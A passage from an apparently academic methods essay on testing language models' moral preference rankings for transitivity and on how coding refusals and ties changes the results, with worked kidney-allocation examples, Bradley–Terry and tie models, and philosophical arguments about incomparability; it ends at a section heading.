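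Discarding neutral answers can select the pairs on which a model is most consistent. In *Mind the Gap*, allowing neutral answers about stated values and then dropping those answers raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated and revealed rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers attribute the increase to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. If that is right, the remaining triples consist of the strongest preferences, where cycles are least likely. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few choices were left to support a stable ranking.

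### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues provide the most detailed test of these measures on moral comparisons. They used seven principles, which were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each of six blocks, ordered from most to least severe, contained a one-sentence violation of each principle. In the fourth block, for instance, a driver runs over a squirrel on purpose (physical care) and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team (loyalty). Five models judged which violation was worse for all 21 pairs in each block, in both presentation orders. This gives 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities (5 models × 6 blocks × 2 orders).

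| Model | Weak utility, of 12 sets | High certainty, of 12 | Random utility, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

Wasson and colleagues read these results as evidence of partial and unstable structure. That is fair for the high certainty model, but the 60% pass rate is stronger evidence of structure than it appears. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of verdicts on seven items are transitive, so a model with random majorities would almost never pass. The 24 sets that failed also came close to passing, and 15 of them contained only one cyclic triple. Across the whole study, 39 of the 2,100 triples were cyclic, or 1.9%, against 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues, who also forced a choice between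 two options, reported a similarly low rate of cycles for their largest models but drew a much more confident conclusion about coherent values. The conclusions differ partly because Wasson and colleagues count whole sets, which fail if even one of their 35 triples is cyclic, while Mazeika and colleagues count the cycles themselves.

Llama 4 passed the high certainty test once but never passed the random utility test, so one of its sets was decisive but inconsistent by the random utility standard. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 show how this is possible. All three are above 0.9 and agree with one order, but their triple sum is 1.03, slightly over the limit of 1. Under half votes, a refusal share of 6% on each pair would turn this failure into a pass.

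In this study the coding rule makes little difference, because the two permitted answers held at least 98.4% of the probability on average for every model. If the same choices came with a refusal share *s* of 0.25 on every pair, discarding refusals would still give 36 passes for the weak utility model, 8 for high certainty and 13 for random utility. Half votes would keep the 36 weak utility passes but leave none for high certainty. Random utility passes would stay at 13 or rise, because equal refusal shares can create such passes but never remove them. A researcher could then describe the same models as less decisive or as more consistent, depending on which test the report put first.

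People did better than the models on the weak test. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the human study on which Wasson and colleagues modeled their design, all 28 participants satisfied the weak utility model, although a version with a tighter limit on errors performed poorly. The comparison is not quite even, because a person's choice probabilities are estimated from repeated answers and the test has to allow for chance. The models' probabilities were taken directly from the first token and tested without that allowance.

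Swapping the order of the two options was enough to change the weak utility verdict in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Grok's ranking in the fourth block almost completely reversed, with physical care moving from the worst violation to the second least bad. Answering by position could produce such a reversal. If a script lists the items in a fixed sequence, a model that always answers "1" will rank them in that sequence and pass all three tests. When the options are swapped, it will pass again with exactly the reverse ranking. A recording error that left the labels unswapped would look the same. So a pass in one presentation order is weak evidence of a moral ranking unless the other order gives the same ranking.

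The models also answered without reasoning, and it is hard to guess what reasoning would change. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that models comparing pairs of texts were less transitive when they reasoned first, even though their judgments were more accurate.

### An order that comes from averaging

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and random utility tests, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Gemini passed the random utility test after averaging, though it had not passed it in any single set. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order matched none of the orders from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say this is also true of GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged order appears in both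 versions of the fourth block.

Averaging creates such passes for the same reason that half votes do. When refusal shares are equal, half votes average the model's choices with a fair coin. An average of mixes of orders is also a mix of orders, so averaging can never turn passes on the random utility test into a failure, and it pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, where the test is easier to pass. For the weak utility model, averaging can create a pass or remove one. Wasson and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits an order, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

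The averaged order is also weak evidence of how a model ranks the principles. People rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the violation of loyalty in every block, so a model could put physical care first because killing an animal is worse than praising a rival, even if it has no general ranking of care and loyalty.

### A reporting routine

Four steps make the effect of the coding rule visible:

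1. For each pair and each presentation order, report the number of replies for either side, the number that name no winner, and *s*. Mark pairs with *s* above 0.2, where half votes rule out high certainty, and triples whose three refusal shares add up to 2 or more, where half votes guarantee a pass on the triple sum.
2. Run every test under every rule, and report how many triples are complete under each. Say which version of the 0.5 test applies to exact ties.
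3. Compute the best and worst cases. Let each choice probability take any value between its lower bound (all non-choice replies go to the other side) and its upper bound (they all go to this side), and check whether any set of values passes and whether any fails.
4. If the probabilities come from sampled replies, allow for chance. Song and colleagues did this for choices between gambles with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data support a transitive model and a model without restrictions. They calculated 600 and found only 11 clear violations, all in models trained for chat or instructions.

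Here is how the second and third steps work for three patients, with 100 replies per pair:

| Pair | Replies for each patient | No winner | Range of the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 70, B 10 | 20 | P(AB) from 0.70 to 0.90 |
| B and C | B 60, C 20 | 20 | P(BC) from 0.60 to 0.80 |
| A and C | A 15, C 25 | 60 | P(AC) from 0.15 to 0.75 |

| Rule | Weak utility model | Triple sum |
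|---|---|---|
| Discard | Fail | 1.25, fail |
| Half votes | Fail | 1.05, fail |
| Record a tie when "no winner" is the largest share | Fail if ties have to be transitive | Not defined |
| Record a verdict only if one patient wins more than half of all replies | No complete triple | No complete triple |
| Best case | Pass | 0.55, pass |
| Worst case | Fail | 1.55, fail |

The language model is intransitive if non-choice replies are discarded or counted as half votes, but not in the best case, so the replies do not establish intransitivity. They do establish that it fails the high certainty model, because no way of filling in the non-choice replies brings B to 0.9 against C, or C to 0.9 against B. Whether it fails the weak utility model depends entirely on the 60 replies about A and C. The cycle disappears if at least 35 of them would go to A in a forced choice, so that pair is the one to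 ask about again.

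## Fitting an ordering that keeps ties and refusals

Researchers who compare dozens of items usually fit a statistical model that gives each item a score and then rank the items by score. The most common one is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. Each item has a positive strength λ, and

P(A beats B) = λA/(λA + λB)

If patient A has strength 4 and patient B has strength 1, A should win 80% of their comparisons. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, and it can be read as the odds that A wins, here 4 to 1 (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Every item gets a number, so the result is always a weak order, even if the language model refused to answer half the questions.

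The formula has no outcome for a reply without a winner, so the researcher has to code those replies first. With 30 replies for A, 10 for B and 60 for neither, discarding gives odds of 3 to 1 and half votes give 1.5 to 1. On a single pair the two rules always agree about who is ahead, but they can disagree about the ordering once the model has to fit several pairs at the same time. Suppose a language model gives these replies about three patients:

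| Pair | Replies for each patient | No winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 52, B 48 | 0 |
| A and C | A 80, C 20 | 0 |
| B and C | B 40, C 0 | 60 |

Setting A's strength to 1, the fitted strengths are:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1 | 1.14 | 0.17 | B, A, C |
| Half votes | 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | A, B, C |

After discarding, B's record against C is 40–0, while A's is 80–20. The Bradley–Terry model can only fit B's unbeaten record by making B stronger, which outweighs A's narrow lead over B and puts B first. Counting the discarded answers as half votes changes B's record against C to 70–30, which is worse than A's 80–20, so A comes first.

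The discarded data also fit the Bradley–Terry model badly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that this model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Here B beats C every time and A is slightly ahead of B, so A would have to beat C every time as well. No set of strengths can reproduce these choices exactly.

### Adding ties as a third outcome

Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the strengths and adds a parameter δ for how common ties are. In the notation of *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), the probabilities are

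P(A wins) = λA/(λA + λB + δ√(λAλB))

P(tie) = δ√(λAλB)/(λA + λB + δ√(λAλB))

If A has strength 4, B has strength 1 and δ = 1, the square root of the product of the strengths is 2 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. A wins with probability 4/7, B wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7. Setting δ to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 starts from a judge who cannot detect small differences. It has a threshold θ of at least 1, and *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) gives win probabilities equivalent to

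P(A wins) = λA/(λA + θλB)

With the same strengths and θ = 2, A wins with probability 4/6 and B with probability 1/9, which leaves 2/9 for a tie.

If a researcher ignores the ties in the example above, A still wins four times as often as B in Davidson's model, as their strengths imply, but six times as often in Rao and Kupper's model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains that Davidson built his model to keep the ratio that the strengths imply, a property that comes from Luce's choice axiom, and that Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property. The table shows what each coding rule would produce if a judge's replies followed each model.

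| Model, strengths 4 and 1 | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share, discard | A's share, half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | 20% | None | 80% | 80% |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 80% | 71% |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 11% | 22% | 86% | 78% |

If a judge behaves as Rao and Kupper assume, discarding ties overstates the difference between the patients, and counting them as half votes understates it. Forcing that judge to answer would remove the threshold and give 80%, between the other two results. McElfresh and colleagues found the same pattern overall in their first kidney study, so a threshold is a reasonable explanation for many of the coin flips. It can't explain the individual questions where the forced share fell outside that range, unless that happened by chance.

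*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated". The first step determines whether there is a winner, and the second determines which item wins. Rao and Kupper's model cannot be split this way because its threshold affects both.

Davidson's model often gives the same ordering as half votes. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that if every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model's ranking is the same as awarding two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. This is equivalent to counting half votes, so Davidson's model would also put A first in the three-patient example. Its advantage over half votes is that it predicts how many ties each pair should have, which the researcher can check.

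### When refusals do not mean that two items are close

Both models make ties most likely between items of equal strength. With δ = 1, Davidson's model gives a tie probability of 33% for equal strengths, 29% for strengths of 4 and 1, and 9% for strengths of 100 and 1. This pattern is sensible for declared ties, but refusals can follow a different one. A language model may decline to compare two patients because the comparison is sensitive, even when their strengths are far apart.

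Suppose patient D is like A but has a criminal record. The language model answers as follows:

| Pair | Replies for A | Replies for the other patient | No winner | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.22 |
| A and D | 38 | 2 | 60 | 6.9 |

The last column is a quick test of whether Davidson's model suits the data. In that model, ties divided by the square root of (wins × losses) should equal δ for every pair, apart from chance. Here one value is about 30 times the other. A single fitted δ will fall between them, so the model will predict too many ties for A and C and too few for A and D. It will also count the 60 refusals as evidence that D's claim is nearly as strong as A's, although the 38–2 split among the actual choices suggests that A's is much stronger.

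Glickman (2025) writes in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that practitioners rarely adopt these models because they often fit poorly. His own model, which he applied to US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019, allows ties to be more frequent between stronger players and the advantage of playing first to vary with strength. A similar model might suit a language model that refuses more often when both options are grave, or that is influenced more by the order of the options on some pairs than on others. It would not help with patient D, whose record triggers the refusals. For that, the researcher could let δ depend on a property of the pair, such as whether the question mentions a criminal record.

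### Models of why people do not choose

McElfresh and colleagues built five models around different reasons for flipping a coin. Each patient *i* has a value *u*(*i*), and each possible response gets a score. The person chooses the response with the highest score after random noise, which makes the probability of a response

e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three responses)

The five models differ only in their scoring rules, in which *t* is a threshold. The last column shows the result of each rule for A, who is 30 with no children, and B, who is 55 with two. In this example, A's youth is worth 2, B's children are worth 1 and *t* is 0.5.

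| Reason for the coin flip | Score for choosing *i* over *j* | Score for the coin | Coin flips for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference (Min-δ) | *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) | *t* | 35% |
| Large difference (Max-δ) | *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) | 2 × the size of the difference − *t* | 59% |
| Both undesirable (Min-U) | *u*(*i*) | *t* | 14% |
| Both desirable (Max-U) | *u*(*i*) | 2 × the lower value − *t* | 31% |
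| Conflict between features (Dom) | *i*'s smallest advantage over *j* on any feature | *t* | 77% |

In the small-difference model, for example, choosing A scores 2 − 1 = 1, choosing B scores −1, and the coin scores 0.5. In the conflict model, A's smallest advantage is −1, because A has no children, and B's is −2, because B is older. Both scores are well below the coin's 0.5, so the coin wins most of the time. (The threshold plays a different role in each model, so the percentages illustrate the calculation and are not a fair comparison. For Max-U, the paper's appendix has a different coin score, with the higher value in place of twice the lower one.)

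The small-difference model is Davidson's model in another notation. The two give identical probabilities if each strength is e^(2*u*) and δ is e^*t*. A researcher could therefore try the other four models when Davidson's model fits badly. In the two desirability models, refusals can depend on how good or bad both options are, and in the conflict model they can depend on trade-offs. The conflict model needs a value for each feature, so a researcher can't apply it directly to moral violations described in a sentence.

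McElfresh and colleagues also model what an indecisive person does when there is no coin option. The person first draws a response as if the coin were available. If the draw is a coin flip, then with probability *h* the person keeps drawing until a patient comes up, and otherwise picks a patient at random. (The paper calls this probability *q*, and its printed formula attaches *q* to the random pick, contrary to the description in the text.) This leads to a simple result:

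forced share = *h* × (discard share) + (1 − *h*) × (half-vote share)

If *h* is 1, discarding predicts the forced answers perfectly, and if *h* is 0, half votes do. In the example, the small-difference model gives A a discard share of 88% and a half-vote share of 75%, so the forced share must be between 75% and 88%. The pooled votes from the first kidney study imply an *h* of about 0.54. The formula does not fit cases where nearly everyone who flipped a coin would have picked the same patient if forced to choose, as seems to have happened on question 10 of that study.

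### Testing the models on 264 people

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave participants 40 pairs of patients each. The patients were aged 25 to 70, had up to two dependents and had one to five drinks. One group could flip a coin and the other had to choose. After removing people who failed attention checks, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who had already died, the researchers had 132 people in each group. They also left out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did.

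They fitted every model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They measured fit by the average log probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so values closer to zero are better. Guessing at random among three responses scores −1.10.

| Model | Best for, coin allowed (106 people) | Best for, forced (132 people) | Median test fit, coin allowed | Median test fit, forced |
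|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | −0.85 | −0.47 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 | −0.90 | −0.47 |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 1 | −0.88 | −0.56 |
| Both desirable | 22 | 1 | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 | −0.95 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | −0.90 | −0.55 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| Small neural network | 30 | 61 | −1.15 | −0.49 |

(The paper's text describes these counts as based on training fit, and the table's caption on test fit. The neural network's median training fit was close to perfect, so it would have come first for nearly everyone on that measure. The caption is probably right.)

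McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model describes everyone, and that some people flip coins for reasons other than near-equality. The overall pattern supports this, but the counts are weak evidence about any particular person. The median fits of the small-difference and both-desirable models differ by 0.02 per answer, so a set of 20 answers is only about 1.5 times as probable under one model as under the other.

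In the forced group, the small-difference and large-difference models have the same median fit, even though they assume opposite reasons for indecision. So a researcher who has only forced answers may learn which patients people favor, but not when or why they would have declined to choose.

A researcher could apply the same models to a language model and collect thousands of answers instead of 40, making differences in fit much easier to detect. But all five models derive indecision from the values of the options, so the researcher would have to add a term for topics that a developer has trained the language model to avoid.

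### Random picks and several orderings

Chawla and colleagues instead used a model that allows up to five orderings, each with its own weight, Bradley–Terry strengths and α, the probability that a choice is treated as a fair coin toss. For every answer, the model draws an ordering according to the weights, then applies that ordering's α and strengths.

They summarize the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. The table shows the results for their self-driving car experiment, which uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine project.

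| Source of the choices | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (the fitting procedure did not converge well) | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

The human choices split into three orderings of whom to protect. The largest, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, resembles neither. Gemma 4's single ordering is similar to the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but its overall ranking is almost uncorrelated with Gemma 3's (0.06).

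To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the choices for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the model with several orderings predicted the hidden choices at least as well as both versions with one ordering, and the gains on the Moral Machine were among the largest. This is good evidence that the model with several orderings describes some of the choices better, but weaker evidence that each ordering is a separate moral outlook, because similar patterns appeared when the language models compared the populations of US cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, although Denver is the 19th largest city. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, and similar confusion could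 affect choices about particular pedestrians.

Gemma 4 is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. Its Moral Machine choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ordering with independent errors would allow, yet the fitted model found only one ordering. Something else must explain the inconsistency, perhaps errors that are correlated across comparisons, which they acknowledge their method can't distinguish from several orderings. The results for DeepSeek-R1 should also be treated cautiously, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered five orderings less accurately than fewer. It also failed when random picks dominated the data, which is when α matters most.

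Chawla and colleagues discard refusals before fitting, so a pair with many refusals just has fewer choices. Counting refusals as half votes would not solve this, because α has the same value for every pair within an ordering. Suppose the language model picks A over an 80-year-old patient in all 100 replies. With a single ordering, α must then be close to zero, since random picks would have given the older patient some wins. With half votes, A's share against D, the patient with a criminal record, is 68%. If α is near zero, that share implies that A is about twice as strong as D, although D won just 2 of the 40 actual choices.

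Giving each pair its own α would not be enough either. A half-vote share of 68% could come from frequent random picks and a strong preference, or from no random picks and a weak preference, so the researcher also needs the refusal count to tell them apart. The researcher could fit one model that predicts refusals from properties of the pair and a separate Bradley–Terry model of the remaining choices. The refusals about D would no longer make D look stronger. As with discarding, the ordering would still depend on the assumption that the remaining choices are a fair sample.

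### Publishing a partial order

All the models so far rank every item. A researcher can instead publish a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a reason to allow this when AI systems learn from human choices. People who have to choose between options they find incomparable may answer differently each time, which makes them look irrational to the system. The same could be true of a language model that has to answer "A" or "B". A pair may also be unranked only because the language model refused to answer, so the published order should give the reason for each gap.

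A simple way to build a partial order is to record a verdict only where one item wins more than half of all replies. The researcher then checks the verdicts for cycles and adds further verdicts that follow by transitivity. If the language model ranks A above B and B above C but declines to compare A with C, transitivity puts A above C. The published order should mark that verdict as inferred, since the model never gave it. The majority rule gives no direct verdict on a pair with a refusal share of 0.50 or more, so a model that declines half the questions on every pair would produce no ordering at all.

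Whether the gaps matter depends on what the user needs. Suppose A ranks above C, and B is unranked against both. Three full rankings are consistent with this: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. A hospital with one kidney to allocate can rule out C but must choose between A and B some other way, perhaps by coin toss. A full ranking that puts A first only because of how the researcher coded the refusals doesn't help the hospital choose.

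Some users need every item in a single ranking. A waiting list must give each patient a place, the usual rank correlations between two language models require a position for each item, and some training methods need a single score per answer. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, describe two ways to get a complete ranking with ties from a language model that can answer "indifferent". One gives each item a point for every item it beats and half a point for every tie. The other merges items into one tied group whenever a chain of "at least as good as" verdicts leads from each to the other.

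Both methods can change the language model's judgments. Suppose its replies tie patients A and B, tie B and C, and rank A above C. Scoring gives A 1.5 points, B 1 and C 0.5, so both ties become strict rankings. Merging puts all three patients in one group, so A and C become tied. Karnysheva and colleagues also note that their relation may be incomplete if the language model gives invalid replies in both presentation orders. Their scoring method assumes there are no invalid replies.

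A researcher who publishes a full ranking can still show which parts of it come from the language model by listing the positions each item could take. In the kidney example, A could be first or second, C could be second or third, and B could be anywhere.

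## Testing whether ties and incomparability claims agree across triples

Declared ties and claims of incomparability both leave a pair without a winner, but they have different consequences for other pairs. If patients B and C have equally strong claims to a kidney, any patient A with a stronger claim than C must also have a stronger claim than B. If B and C are incomparable, A can have a stronger claim than C but not than B. A researcher can therefore check whether a model uses the two answers consistently by asking about all three pairs in a triple and excluding refusals.

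If the format has separate answers for ties and incomparability, each pair gets one of four verdicts, so a triple can take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns, of which 29 are consistent. Ties constrain a triple more than incomparability claims do, because the third patient must stand in the same relation to both tied patients. For example, if B and C tie and A is incomparable with C, then A must also be incomparable with B.

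### The 27 patterns of a triple

Many records show only which option in a pair won, or that neither did. Each of the three pairs in a triple then has three possible results, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. How many of these are consistent depends on what "neither" means.

| Pairs without a winner | Patterns | Consistent if those pairs are ties (weak order) | Consistent if they are incomparable (partial order) | No preference cycle |
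|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The first row is the same as a forced choice, where 6 of the 8 patterns are orders and 2 are cycles. In the second row, half of the 12 patterns have one patient who beats both of the others or loses to both, which is consistent whether the unranked pair is tied or incomparable. The other half contain a chain, such as A over B and B over C, with no winner between A and C, which is inconsistent either way. In the third row, consistency depends on whether the unranked pairs are ties or incomparable. If A beats C and B is unranked against both, B can be incomparable with both but can't tie with both.

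A model that chose among the three verdicts at random for each pair would pass 13/27 of the time (48%) if its unranked pairs count as ties, 70% if they count as incomparable, and 93% if only cycles count as failures. Under forced choice it would pass 75% of the time. Raw pass rates from different readings therefore can't be compared. Suppose a model passes on 80% of triples when unranked pairs count as incomparable and on 70% when they count as ties. Correcting for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa gives 0.33 for incomparability and 0.42 for ties, which reverses their order.

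A forced-choice pass rate of 85% would come to 0.40, so it would also be slightly less impressive than the 70%.

These chance rates assume that a third of all pairs have no winner. The right baseline for a particular model depends on how often it names none:

| Pairs without a winner | Chance rate, ties | Chance rate, incomparability | Chance rate, no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
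| 10% | 67% | 70% | 82% |
| 33% | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 41% | 78% | 97% |
| 80% | 57% | 95% | Over 99% |

A model that hardly ever names a winner will look almost perfectly consistent if its failures to choose count as incomparability. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "no preference" on every pair of the 11 countries, and those answers would pass on all 165 triples under every reading. Only triples with at most one unranked pair can fail the partial-order test, so a report should include the number of such triples.

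Random verdicts are less likely to pass the test on larger sets of items, as *Aligning with Logic* (2024) points out for forced choices. With four items, random forced choices form an order 38% of the time (24 of 64 patterns). When pairs can also go unranked, random verdicts form a weak order 10% of the time and a partial order 30%.

### Ties that come from a threshold

Someone can have good reasons for ties that fail the weak-order test. R. Duncan Luce described such a case in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). In a *semiorder*, each item has a value *v*, and one item ranks above another only if the difference is large enough to notice:

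A ranks above B if *v*(A) > *v*(B) + *t*

Here *t* is the threshold. A judge who ignores age differences of less than three years ties a 30-year-old with a 32-year-old and the 32-year-old with a 34-year-old, but ranks the 30-year-old above the 34-year-old. The coffee cups that differ by one grain of sugar follow the same pattern.

A threshold makes ties intransitive, but it can't produce a preference cycle. If A exceeds B by more than *t*, and B exceeds C by more than *t*, then A exceeds C by more than 2*t*. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies language models that judge the quality of texts, attributes some of their cycles to differences below a "just noticeable" threshold. But a judge that could declare ties would tie such texts, so these differences produce cycles only when the judge has to pick a winner and settles close calls arbitrarily or by an irrelevant cue. If this is what happens, allowing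 ties should remove most of the cycles.

*ELSPR* also describes a second source of cycles, conflict between criteria, and here a neutral answer would have to mean something else. Imagine three texts with these ranks:

| Text | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| 2 | Worst | Best | Middle |
| 3 | Middle | Worst | Best |

A judge who picks whichever text wins on two of the three criteria will choose text 2 over text 1, text 1 over text 3, and text 3 over text 2. A judge who is allowed to call texts incomparable might do so for all three pairs, which is consistent. The same could happen with patients who differ in age, dependents and drinking.

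For three items, semiorders and partial orders allow the same 19 patterns, so no single triple can distinguish ties below a threshold from incomparability. A set of four items can distinguish them, because 36 of the 219 partial orders on four items are not semiorders.

### A chain with a gap

Six of the 27 patterns contain no cycle but are inconsistent under both readings. In the kidney example, the model ranks A above B and B above C, but treats A and C as equal or incomparable. If A and C were equal, B would rank both above and below A. If they were incomparable, A would still rank above C, because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. A threshold below which differences count as ties doesn't remove the inconsistency either, since A and C differ by more than either pair the model ranked.

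The chain with a gap is therefore the most useful pattern to count when a researcher doesn't know what a model's neutral answers mean. Among triples with exactly one unranked pair, random verdicts produce a chain half the time, so a consistent model's rate should be far below 50%.

The pattern can arise because A and C differ only by two years, and a model might answer "equal" for any pair of nearly identical patients, regardless of its answers about B. It can also arise when the model's answers are close to forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits each item's lead over another into a part that follows from scores and a part that runs in a circle. Suppose the scores give A a lead of 10 points over B, B a lead of 10 over C, and A a lead of 20 over C, while the circular part adds 20 points for A against B, B against C, and C against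 A. The total leads are then 30, 30 and 0. A and C look tied because the two parts cancel, although neither part alone makes them equal. A slightly stronger circular part would put C ahead of A and complete the cycle.

### Improving one option slightly

Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell a tie from incomparability, and it also works as an experiment. Wang illustrates it with Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. If the options were equal, any improvement to one of them should make it the better option. But if the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, he would probably still be torn, which suggests that the options were not equal.

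In the kidney example, patient A is already a small improvement on patient C, because they differ only in that A is two years younger. The researcher asks a model to compare B with C, then B with A, and checks that it ranks A above C. These are the same three comparisons as before, so the test is a triple in which one comparison has a clear winner. The table shows what each pair of answers would mean.

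| B and C | B and A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A wins | A tie that breaks, as it should |
| Equal | Equal | Not an exact tie |
| Equal | Cannot be compared | Inconsistent |
| Cannot be compared | Cannot be compared | Consistent with incomparability |
| Cannot be compared | A wins | Also consistent, since an improvement may be enough |
| Cannot be compared | Equal | Inconsistent, because B would then have to beat C |
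| Cannot be compared | B wins | Inconsistent for the same reason |

Each of the two pairs that involve B can receive four verdicts, which gives 16 combinations. Eight of these are consistent, so random answers would pass half the time.

The check on A and C matters because a two-year age difference might not affect a model's choice, just as most people in the kidney study preferred a coin flip when the only difference was one drink a week. If a model rates A and C equal, the younger age doesn't count as an improvement for that model, and the test can't be applied. The researcher would have to try a larger difference, but one large enough to outweigh B's two children would turn both a tie and a claim of incomparability into a preference.

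### An objection to the test

The philosophical argument behind the test has four steps:

1. Neither B nor C has the stronger claim.
2. A has a stronger claim than C.
3. A does not have a stronger claim than B.
4. If B and C were equal, A would have a stronger claim than B.

It follows that B and C are not equal, even though neither is better. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the fourth step assumes a form of transitivity, namely that strict preference carries over through a tie. Someone who insists on completeness instead can use the same first three steps to conclude that B and C must be equal, because neither is better, and that transitivity therefore fails.

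Philosophers have tried to state the argument without this assumption. Ruth Chang uses the principle that equal options can replace each other in any comparison. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter offer a version that they say relies only on logic. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* replies that both versions depend on the same assumption in another form. Options that are equal in value need not be identical, so logic alone doesn't allow swapping B for C. This seems right. The coffee cups show how the swap can fail, since two neighbouring cups can tie with each other while only one of them ties with a third.

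Another defense is that transitivity is more secure than completeness. The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and the 2023 paper weakly favors keeping transitivity. But money pump arguments for transitivity usually assume completeness, so they are a poor reason to prefer transitivity to completeness. Messerli and Reuter's own survey also suggests that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases.

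Donald Regan rejects the first three steps instead. He argues that a fully rational person would never be justified in holding all three, and should say only that they are unsure how the options compare. Wang disagrees with the view that such choices are hard only because people lack knowledge, and calls it a minority position. The view still matters for models, because "I'm not sure which claim is stronger" is a hedge and shouldn't count as a claim of incomparability.

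If a model answers "equal" both before and after the improvement, the researcher knows that its ties aren't transitive, but not whether it has a threshold or uses "equal" for options it can't compare. A second improvement can help to tell these apart. Suppose a patient E is like A and C but is 34, and the model ranks A above C and C above E. If B ties with E because of a fixed threshold, *v*(B) is at most *v*(E) + *t*. Since A beats C and C beats E, each by more than *t*, *v*(A) is more than *v*(E) + 2*t*, so A must beat B.

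| Why B and E have no winner | B and E (age 34) | B and C (age 32) | B and A (age 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Equal | C wins | A wins |
| Difference below a fixed threshold | Equal | Equal or C wins | A wins |
| Incomparability | No winner | No winner or C wins | No winner or A wins |

If B stays unranked against all three, a fixed threshold can't be the explanation. This is one of the two kinds of partial order on four items that semiorders exclude. (The other has two separate pairs, each with a clear winner, and no verdict between the pairs. A researcher could look for it by improving B as well.)

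Even the second improvement leaves one alternative open, that a model's threshold for age differences depends on which patients are compared. The model might distinguish otherwise identical patients two years apart in age, but need a ten-year difference when the patients also differ in number of children. B could then stay level with all three patients although their claims were only roughly equal. Asking about a wider range of ages would at least show how rough the equality would have to be to explain the answers.

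### Following someone else's preferences

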